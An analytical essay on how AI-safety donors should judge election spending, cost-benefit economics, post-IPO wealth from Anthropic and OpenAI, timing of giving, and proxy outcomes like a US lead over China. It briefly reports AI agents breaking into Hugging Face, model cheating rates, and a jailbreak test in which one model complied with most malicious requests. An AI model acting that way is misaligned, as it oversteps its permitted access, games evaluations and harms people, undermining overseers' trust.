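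Foushee's race is the best case for crediting donors with a victory. At $300 a vote, the figure Neyman assumed for New York, $1.6 million would have won about 5,300 votes, several times the margin of victory. But the value of that victory depends on how differently Foushee's opponent would have voted on AI.

The Bores campaign shows how quickly the return on election money can fall. At Neyman's ordinary price of about $190,000 per percentage point, $15 million would have raised Bores's chance of winning by 79 points. That is hardly believable in a race where the other side was also spending millions. Neyman's price was for the first donations and is a poor guide to the effect of donations made after many millions have been spent.

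Win rates are an even worse guide. By summer, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, but a committee can get such a record by backing people who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separates safe races from close ones for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If a candidate already has a 95 percent chance of winning, a donation can raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points.

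Safety groups should apply the same test to their own successes. By Gage's count, two populist groups opposed 11 candidates over AI, and all 11 lost. But the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. He also thinks the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely. If he is right, the most important change for AI policy came from an election that AI donors did little to decide.

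Voters may also have slowed AI by going against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, which few safety donors had planned. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Many of these voters were worried about electricity bills. But a company that cannot build in one state may build in another.

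At the highest break-even rate, the $44.4 million that safety and populist groups spent would have to raise the chance of an early month of slowdown by only 0.14 percentage points, an effect too small for any election result to confirm or rule out.

### The industry's own calls to slow down

Some of the strongest pressure for a slowdown in 2026 came from inside the AI companies. In July more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

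In November Amodei gave details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Later that month Altman and Brockman proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that companies could easily game that measure.

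No public evidence shows that donors caused any of this. The employees and executives knew the technology firsthand, and Brockman had helped fund the campaign against Bores. Years of advocacy may have shaped their beliefs, but the models themselves may have done so too.

These proposals could make a donor's next dollar worth more or less. By Dickens's analogy, money matters most when the outcome is close. If the executives' support raised the chance of a pacing law from 2 percent to 40, a good campaign might decide whether it passes. If their support raised the chance to 95 percent, the campaign would mostly pay for something that was going to happen anyway, and donors could do more by working on the law's details. A lobbyist who got a 60-day wait extended to 90 days early enough would add a month, which might achieve as much as the $100 million campaign would if it succeeded.

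### How advocacy can backfire

The one percentage point in the break-even example is a net figure. If a campaign adds 3 points to the chance of an early slowdown and 2 points to the chance of a reaction that prevents one, the net gain is 1 point. A late success can also do harm. In Gan's main scenario, a one-month pause that starts a month before the end of development raises the probability of catastrophe by nearly 3 points, so a campaign that is equally likely to succeed early or that late is worth almost nothing.

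**Polarisation.** If voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause, the other party may block it. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races, so Republicans have little reason to think supporting safety will protect them. PauseAI tries to avoid the problem by staying nonpartisan, and both super PAC networks run a separate arm for each party. Gethin and Pons found that protests generally don't cause political backlash unless they turn violent. Dickens infers that milder advocacy is also unlikely to backfire, though he admits he has no direct evidence. The inference is shaky because lobbying can provoke an organised industry even when it doesn't annoy the public.

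Dickens thinks that advocacy stressing how important AI would be has already backfired by encouraging people to build it. He proposes talking about AI's danger instead of its power, but an audience that hears about the danger will usually hear about the power too.

**Bad rules and capture.** A popular movement may produce a law that does little or that companies learn to control. In the discussion of PauseAI's case, one reader relayed the worry that companies would co-opt the movement and become more entrenched, as happened with the American commission meant to regulate the railways. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Another reader replied that the risk of capture is a reason not to try only if a captured regulator would be worse than an unregulated race. Da Rui and Fournes rely on a single clear demand, which is harder to weaken unnoticed,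 and on a central office that can withdraw the PauseAI name from local groups. They do face pressure from within, as an Australian organiser estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI.

Dickens is not very worried about weak laws, because legislators can improve them. Early environmental laws were weak and later ones were stronger, and his brief look at history suggested that weak regulation leads to strong regulation more often than it uses up the will to regulate. But his case for advocacy rests partly on the view that little time is left, and if transformative AI is a few years away, the first law may be the only one. A law could also be worse than weak, since some of the rules in Gan's simulations raised the risk.

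In the Bores race, Neyman had deducted only 10 percent for opponents who spend in response to donations. Opponents spent $8.1 million against Bores, which was 54 percent of the $15 million spent for him. If all of that was a response to his supporters' money, and a dollar had the same effect on either side, the deduction should have been 54 percent. Neyman's launch-day price of $85,000 a point would then rise to about $166,000. The true deduction was probably smaller, because Leading the Future already had a reason to oppose Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. If each dollar of support prompts more than a dollar of equally effective opposition, donations hurt the candidate.

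Opponents' spending can also backfire. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays an analysis by The Intercept, quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry may have spent $8.1 million to replace one supporter of regulation with another.

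## How much to spend, and how fast: economic estimates and the new AI fortunes

Safety groups and populist critics of AI spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give charity shares worth about 2,500 times that amount. Donors this large need some idea of how much total spending on AI risk is justified and how quickly anyone could spend the money well.

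### What removing the risk would be worth

US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

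The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this figure to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

That is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. But the payment protects the rest of a person's life, so people could spread it over 10 or 20 years, at roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

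The $100,000 assumes that the money removes the risk completely. To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones derives a rule for the share of income, s, that people should spend:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk of extinction, and v, which is about 180, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. η is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With a risk of 1 percent and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

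Jones's full model gives much larger estimates. Its main case assumes that a 1 percent risk arrives in ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it. These estimates leave out future generations. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the minimum at 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

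The 15.8 percent is too high by Jones's own value of life. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and, by Jones's figures, lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The model appears to use years of consumption for the value of life but ten-year periods for spending. When both are in years, the first dollar spent in the main case returns about 41 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero.

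Higher risks restore the case for spending. At a risk of 5 percent, the low end of the medians from surveys of AI researchers, the first dollar returns about $2. The simpler rule also still supports a large increase when the units match. For 340 million Americans, it gives

340 million × $10 million × 0.01 × 0.01 = $340 billion

or $34 billion a year for ten years. By one estimate, donors will give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026. But nobody has measured the effectiveness of 0.01, and the answer is proportional to it.

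In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks. They prefer this argument to one based on all future generations, which would justify extreme sacrifices that no democratic government could ask for.

### The planner who would give up a tenth of consumption

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner estimate how much consumption a planner who decides for everyone and wants to maximise human welfare would give up to make advanced AI certainly safe. They assume that safe AI would raise economic growth to between 5 and 40 percent a year. Even if the AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at once and a further 1 percent chance of doing so after 50 years, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, for ever.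 With growth of 30 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, the figure is about 25 percent.

The stakes are high in this model because extinction would destroy an enormously wealthy future as well as current lives. The results also depend on the subsistence level of consumption, at which the model sets the value of life to zero. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. If they consumed 50 times that level, the lowest sacrifice would fall from 12 percent to about 5 percent.

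Growiec and Prettner also consider a planner who can refuse to build the AI. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, this planner accepts up to a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, as most of the estimates they cite suggest, the limit is 0.28 percent. In Bostrom's simplest model, the limit was 97 percent. Much of the gap comes from how each model values a longer or richer life, a question that AI safety research will not settle.

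### Why willingness to pay is not cost-effectiveness

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but they calculate only what safety would be worth, not how much of it the next billion dollars would buy. Jones's calculation includes an assumption about how effective the spending would be.

The difference matters most to a donor who could spend the money elsewhere. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Jones's results to argue that the United States alone should spend thousands of times more on AI safety than the world did in 2024. One reader replied that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, a 2,000th of the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was addressing governments, which already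 use the $10 million figure when deciding how much to spend on protecting their own citizens.

A government can therefore approve a safety programme that costs $1 million per life saved, while a donor who could give to any charity in the world should reject it. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the probability of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000, to save as many lives in expectation.

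| Assumption about AI safety spending | Fall in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's main case, first dollars | 0.00001 points | 900 | $1.1 million |
| Break-even with charities at $5,000 a life | 0.0025 points | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| Invented rate used for Anthropic's investors | 0.1 points | 8 million | $125 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 9,000. Jones's main case assumes that spending is very ineffective, since $31 trillion buys only a quarter of a percentage point. The bottom row is a guess, but if it is right, AI safety would be 40 times as good as the charities. On the impersonal view, a far lower rate would be enough. The $5,000 price applies only while good health programmes still need money, and a donor with $100 billion would probably fully fund the cheapest ones.

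### The money now arriving

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2 percent of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Three days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

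Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. An estimate for the end of the first day was lower, at $1.27 trillion, but it seems to count fewer shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, a stake worth $112 billion at the offering price.

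Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a further $232 billion, according to a figure cited in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Some have pledged to donate part of their holdings, and the company matched early employees' gifts at three to one.

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies a company worth about $500 billion. At the $852 billion valuation PBS reported, the stake would be worth over $220 billion. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it said the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

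| Source of money | Approximate value | Main obstacle to spending it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | $75 billion | Needed stockholders' approval; overseers undisclosed in October |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | No public schedule |
| Anthropic employees' shares | $232 billion, partly pledged | Most shares locked until spring 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion to $220 billion | Wealth is in OpenAI shares |

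Only a fraction of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic's donors also support global health and animal welfare, and its fund has mentioned labour markets. In one online forecast, about 7 percent of Anthropic's total value eventually pays for good AI safety work. At the offering price, that is $105 billion, or about 65 times the field's budget for 2026. A single foundation, Coefficient Giving, currently supplies around $1.2 billion of that budget, or three quarters.

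Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). If 7 percent of that sum went to AI safety, the field's budget would nearly triple.

### Give now or give later

The organisations that could use this money are small. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant, as Stan reports. To spend $10 billion, a donor would have to find recipients for about 280 grants of that size. Even handing out cash takes preparation. GiveDirectly, which sends money to poor households by mobile phone, told Pollard that it had spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth and had arranged a larger supply of phones. Training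 people to run AI safety projects probably takes longer than these preparations.

Despite these reasons to wait, short AI timelines are a reason to spend sooner, because a grant that arrives after people have lost control of AI achieves nothing. In Gan's model, early safety research is also worth more than the same research done later.

A simple formula puts these considerations together. Suppose the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion as the field's funding outgrows its ability to use it. A dollar kept for a year is then worth

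(1 + r) × (1 − h) / (1 + g)

of a dollar given today, where r is the return on investment, h is the chance that the money comes too late, and g is how much faster other donors' giving grows than the field's capacity. All the inputs below are illustrative, although 60 percent is roughly how fast giving to AI safety has been growing.

| Return on investment | Chance of coming too late | Excess growth in other giving | Value of a dollar kept for a year |
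|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | None | $1.02 |
| 20% | 30% | None | $0.84 |
| 20% | 15% | 60% | $0.64 |
| 100% | 15% | 60% | $1.06 |
| 20% | 15% | 400% | $0.20 |

Waiting makes little difference at ordinary rates of return if the field can expand as fast as its funding. If funding grows faster than the field can expand, giving now does more good unless the donor's investments are growing extraordinarily fast. If giving rises fivefold when Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, as in the last row, a dollar given before the spring would do five times as much good as one invested for a year and then given.

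Many of the new donors cannot act on this yet. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Those shares would be worth at most about $23 billion at the offering price, which is still far more than AI safety organisations could use in a year. Employees who must wait to sell could make firm pledges now, which would let a nonprofit begin hiring before the money arrives. The pledges would have to be in dollars to be much use, because a nonprofit cannot easily pay salaries on the promise of shares whose price may halve.

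The online forecast reaches a different conclusion for the largest donors. It puts the cost of funding AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence arrives at only about $7 billion in today's money. Spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows by 60 percent annually, while invested money doubles each year:

1.5 / (ln 2 − ln 1.6) ≈ $6.7 billion

The cost estimate depends mostly on the assumption that money doubles every year. At a 20 percent return with five years to go, the same spending costs about $17 billion, which still leaves most of the expected $105 billion unspent.

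The forecaster would use much of the remainder to buy compute for AI systems that do safety research, once AI does most research. By these estimates, which the forecaster calls unstable, giving $1 billion to nonprofits now would lower the probability of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. Saving the same sum for compute would lower it by about 0.04 points with average investments, or perhaps 0.1 with very good ones.

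If those figures are even roughly right, a donor with $1 billion should give it to nonprofits now. A donor with $50 billion could fund every good nonprofit and still have most of the money, so they should invest the rest and prepare to buy compute. This plan could fail because companies in a race may refuse to sell compute at any price when it matters most. Donors who plan to wait should try to secure access by contract well in advance.

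### When donors' wealth depends on AI companies

Most of this wealth will grow if AI companies prosper and shrink if governments restrain them. That gives donors a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, even if they intend to give everything away.

A donor who cares only about reducing risk can have good reason to support a slowdown that lowers the value of their shares. Suppose someone holds $10 billion in Anthropic shares for charity, and an early one-month slowdown would cut their value by 10 percent. The donor would have $1 billion less to give. At the invented rate of 0.1 percentage points per billion dollars, those grants would have lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 points. By the figures from Gan's model, the slowdown itself would lower it by 3.1 points if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and by 0.4 points if it is 5 percent. The donor should support the slowdown in both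 cases. An employee who plans to keep half the shares has a much stronger reason to oppose it.

Bias may affect how the money is spent more than calculation does. One critic expects Anthropic's shareholders to fund inoffensive safety research, of the kind AI companies already do, because people who think the race is too dangerous would mostly not have joined it. Another participant replied that the company's leaders seem to favour a slightly slower pace, and Amodei has since called for one publicly. However, Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country, so the fund cannot use them to lobby for a slowdown even if its overseers come to favour one. The restriction does not cover the founders' and employees' personal gifts.

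Stan warns that funding for independent checks on AI companies also increasingly rises and falls with those companies' valuations. Redwood, for example, gets its money from Coefficient Giving, whose founders, Moskovitz and Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. They have moved Anthropic shares to a nonprofit, but it would still have less to spend if Anthropic's valuation fell.

The first two days of trading showed how large these swings can be. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), closed that day at $97.17 (Inquisitr 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation*), and closed the next day at $88.91 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The value of the co-founders' pledge therefore fell from about $150 billion at the opening to about $120 billion at the end of the second day. The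 $30 billion difference equals nearly two decades of AI safety giving at the 2026 rate.

The fund would magnify such swings. If its baseline is the offering price and Anthropic's value rises by half, the fund could own 7 percent of a $2.25 trillion company, or about $158 billion, instead of 5 percent of a $1.5 trillion one.

The head of one charity linked to effective altruism told Pollard that such charities learned from FTX's collapse not to depend on one funder. Anthropic's 5,300 employees would all become poorer at once if the company's share price fell, so relying on them carries some of the same risk as relying on one funder. When returns to spending diminish, this shared risk reduces the good their donations can be expected to do. Suppose every doubling of a field's spending does the same amount of good. If all the field's donors hold an investment equally likely to double or halve,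 their wealth grows by 25 percent on average, but the expected good does not grow, because the gain from doubling equals the loss from halving.

The case for keeping AI shares anyway is the one Tallinn and Roth Tran made, that they pay most when AI advances fastest and safety money is most needed. For example, suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. AI shares double if progress is fast and lose 60 percent if it is slow, while a diversified fund gains 20 percent either way, so both have the same average return. A dollar of safety work is worth 3 units if progress is fast and 1 if it is slow. The expected value of a dollar invested in each is

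AI shares: 0.5 × 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 3.2

Diversified fund: 0.5 × 1.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 2.4

The AI shares win by a third. But this assumes that other donors' wealth stays the same. If they all hold AI shares too, their money doubles when progress is fast, which halves the value of an extra dollar to 1.5 units. When progress is slow, their money shrinks to 40 percent, and an extra dollar is worth 2.5. The comparison becomes

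AI shares: 0.5 × 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 2.5 = 2.0

Diversified fund: 0.5 × 1.2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 × 2.5 = 2.4

The argument was therefore stronger in 2021, when few safety donors owned AI shares. The field now has a very large bet on AI, mostly on Anthropic. If Anthropic failed while a rival built the most dangerous systems, donors would have little money when the risk was high. Holding shares in several AI companies and chip makers would protect against that, but not against a general crash.

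Founders often keep their shares to keep control, but Anthropic's founders don't need to. Zinner explains that their majority of the general vote comes from a single special share with no claim on profits. Once the lock-up allows it, they could sell or give away everything they have pledged without losing that majority.

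## Intermediate outcomes used as proxies

Anthropic's founders will not be able to check directly whether their giving prevented a catastrophe. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control can happen only once, probably years after a funder has spent the money. If it never happens, nobody will know which grant, if any, prevented it. Funders therefore use intermediate outcomes as proxies to judge their spending.

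Doctors and economists have a milder version of this problem. A cancer trial that measured only survival could take many years, so researchers often measure tumours instead. Statisticians have worked out when such a substitution is safe.

### What a proxy has to capture

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition: the proxy must capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. In symbols,

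P(outcome given proxy and treatment) = P(outcome given proxy)

Among patients whose tumours shrank by the same amount, those who took the drug should survive as long as those who did not. This condition fails if the drug also damages the heart, because the damage shortens lives without affecting the tumour. For an AI funder, the condition means that once someone knows the size of a company's lead, learning how the funder produced it should not change their estimate of the risk.

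A single measure rarely captures everything. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 2 points and reading scores by 1. Suppose also that in past records each extra maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each reading point with one 0.3 points higher. The predicted effect on graduation is

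2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3 percentage points

The prediction is right only if the comparison between small and large classes was fair, the two scores capture everything about small classes that affects graduation, and the pattern in the old records still holds.

Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index method on a job-training experiment in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early employment predicts later employment. With six quarters of data from Riverside, they came close to the programme's true effect over nine years. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) applied the method to 200 Netflix experiments and concluded that running many short tests was worth the loss of accuracy.

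All of these checks need past cases with records of both the proxy and the final outcome. No such records exist for human extinction, so nobody can estimate how much each month of a company's lead lowers the risk by comparing worlds that survived with worlds that did not.

Funders guess how much an intermediate outcome will affect the final one. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies predict lasting effects from short experiments, the simplest method is to multiply the short-run effect by a conversion factor. Neyman's guess that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI is such a factor, as is the invented rate of 0.1 percentage points of risk per billion dollars. Unlike a company, an AI funder cannot wait a year and correct the factor.

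Funders can measure the early steps, such as how many votes an advertisement wins or how many researchers a grant trains. They could also count smaller accidents, like the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. But they would have to guess how small accidents relate to the risk of a catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened.

### The heart drugs that worked on the proxy

After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to that drug or a placebo, so the proxy, the number of extra beats, had already improved in everyone who went on to take a drug.

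Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports the final death counts for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
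| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs killed about one in 21 patients who took them, mostly through the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. Extra heartbeats predicted death, but the drugs also harmed patients in some other way that the researchers could not identify.

A proxy can also fail because people find an easy way to improve it without improving the outcome. In an example from Athey and colleagues, people who click on informative advertisements often buy the product. A company that judges its advertisements by clicks may switch to clickbait, which gets more clicks but no more sales. Similarly, a funder who counts safety papers could get more papers but no more safety.

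CAST also shows the danger of overgeneralizing from one failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the evidence, argues that doctors wrongly applied the result to heart conditions the trial had not covered. Similarly, if one safety-minded company made the AI race worse, others would not necessarily do the same.

### One country's lead over another

Many people who worry about AI want the United States to stay ahead of China. The influential 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, argued that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because a tight race is the most dangerous situation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the same argument in more detail. It argues that if Chinese models are close behind, companies will feel pressure to release new models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic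 thinks tighter chip export controls and action against Chinese companies that copy American models could secure a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028.

Anthropic also thinks it matters who is ahead. It fears that the Chinese government would use the best models for repression, and it cites evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion. American companies also differ greatly, as Gray Swan's cheating rates showed.

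A US lead lowers the risk if the United States uses the extra months to test and study models, but using them to get further ahead leaves no extra time for safety work.

How the United States gets its lead also matters. Suppose a funder adds six months to that lead, either by slowing China down or by speeding the United States up. The table shows how much earlier or later the United States reaches advanced AI, depending on how much of the added lead it uses for caution.

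| Source of the six extra months | None spent on caution | Three months spent | All six spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| China slows down | No change | 3 months later | 6 months later |
| The United States speeds up | 6 months earlier | 3 months earlier | No change |

The funder adds six months to the lead in both rows, but the second row never leaves more time for safety than there was at the start. This breaks Prentice's condition, because the size of the lead does not capture everything that matters about how the funder produced it. A funder could still prefer the second row on Bostrom's view that time is most useful once the finished system exists, but only if the United States would stop and use that time. Anthropic wants both tighter export controls and faster adoption of AI in democracies, so its proposals belong partly in each row.

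So far, American officials have mostly used the race as a reason to hurry. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and reports that politicians and companies often cite competition with China to argue for light regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the White House's September 2026 accord with six technology companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety when he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

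Some evidence supports the other side. The White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and in June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. But the June order only limited who could use the models and did not restrict how quickly Anthropic could train their successors.

Even a government that wanted to use its lead for caution might not have a long enough lead. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In May, Anthropic had estimated the American lead at several months or more. The Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (September 2026) that China was closing the gap, but Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*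 (November 2026) that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A nine-month lead would be too short for a two-year delay unless China also slowed down once it had fewer American advances to copy, as the follower does in Gan's model.

These conflicting reports also show how hard the lead is to measure. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities count, and why people treat the best model as decisive when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. A government that expects to fall permanently behind might take more risks with safety, or even use force. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes a lead that large as unlikely for either country.

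An American lead is a poor proxy unless it comes with a commitment about how to use it. A funder who wants the lead for safety's sake has more reason to support controls that slow China than subsidies that speed up the United States, and even more reason to support laws requiring American companies to use their lead time for safety.

### Is it better if advanced AI comes early or late?

On the person-affecting view, an earlier date saves people who would otherwise die waiting. People who care mainly about the long run disagree about which date is better.

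Those who favour a later date expect society to be better prepared, because researchers would have more time, governments would see more warning signs, and AI might improve more gradually. Those who favour an earlier date point out that people worried about AI have unusual influence at today's leading companies, and that today's models may be unusually safe because they learn from human writing. A long wait also means more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could happen first.

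Two researchers put rough numbers on these arguments. They asked how likely the world is to reach a nearly ideal future, assuming that AI systems do not seize control, if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. These are one researcher's estimates, with each probability assuming success in the rows above it:

| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group takes all the power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
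| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values are in charge | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect and decide well | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

In the early case, a sudden jump in AI abilities makes a coup easier and leaves little time for careful decisions. In the late case, the main worry is that an authoritarian China would be more likely to dominate. The other researcher's totals are much lower, at 4.4, 6.8 and 4.2 percent, but 2035 is again the best case. The two researchers worked together, so their agreement is weak evidence, and the first described many of the numbers as guesses.

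If they are right, delay is good up to a point and then harmful. Moving the date from 2027 to 2035 helps even if the chance of an AI takeover stays the same. Moving it from 2035 to 2045 is worthwhile only if the chance of a takeover in 2035 is high. Even if the extra decade removed that risk completely, the chance would have to be above

1 − 0.157/0.275 ≈ 43 percent

or 38 percent on the second researcher's figures.

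But a funder cannot read the value of a delay directly from the table. The estimates describe worlds in which AI happens to arrive late, perhaps because it was hard to build, and that difficulty would also make progress more gradual. A pause imposed by governments could instead end in the rush that the AI Futures Project fears, as companies start using their idle chips. The extra heartbeats in CAST posed a similar problem, since a sign that predicts an outcome may no longer predict it when someone deliberately changes the sign.

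A calendar date also doesn't show what researchers can do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". In Gan's main scenario, an early month of slowdown is worth more than a late one, but the scenario starts when AI has automated software engineering, so the two views are compatible. Both suggest that a funder should count months spent with models that are useful to study but not yet very dangerous, rather than calendar years.

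Amodei reports that AI has been advancing much faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. If full automation of AI research is only a year or two away, a short delay would fall in the period when both researchers think later is better. A campaign for a ban lasting decades would need a different argument.

When it would be best for AI to arrive is also a separate question from when a donor should plan for it to arrive. The same researchers advise people who can start useful work immediately to concentrate on short timelines, but advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035 because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

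### Company leads, developer counts and compute

Much of the early investment in Anthropic relied on a careful company's lead as a proxy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks such a lead influences other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says this influence is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

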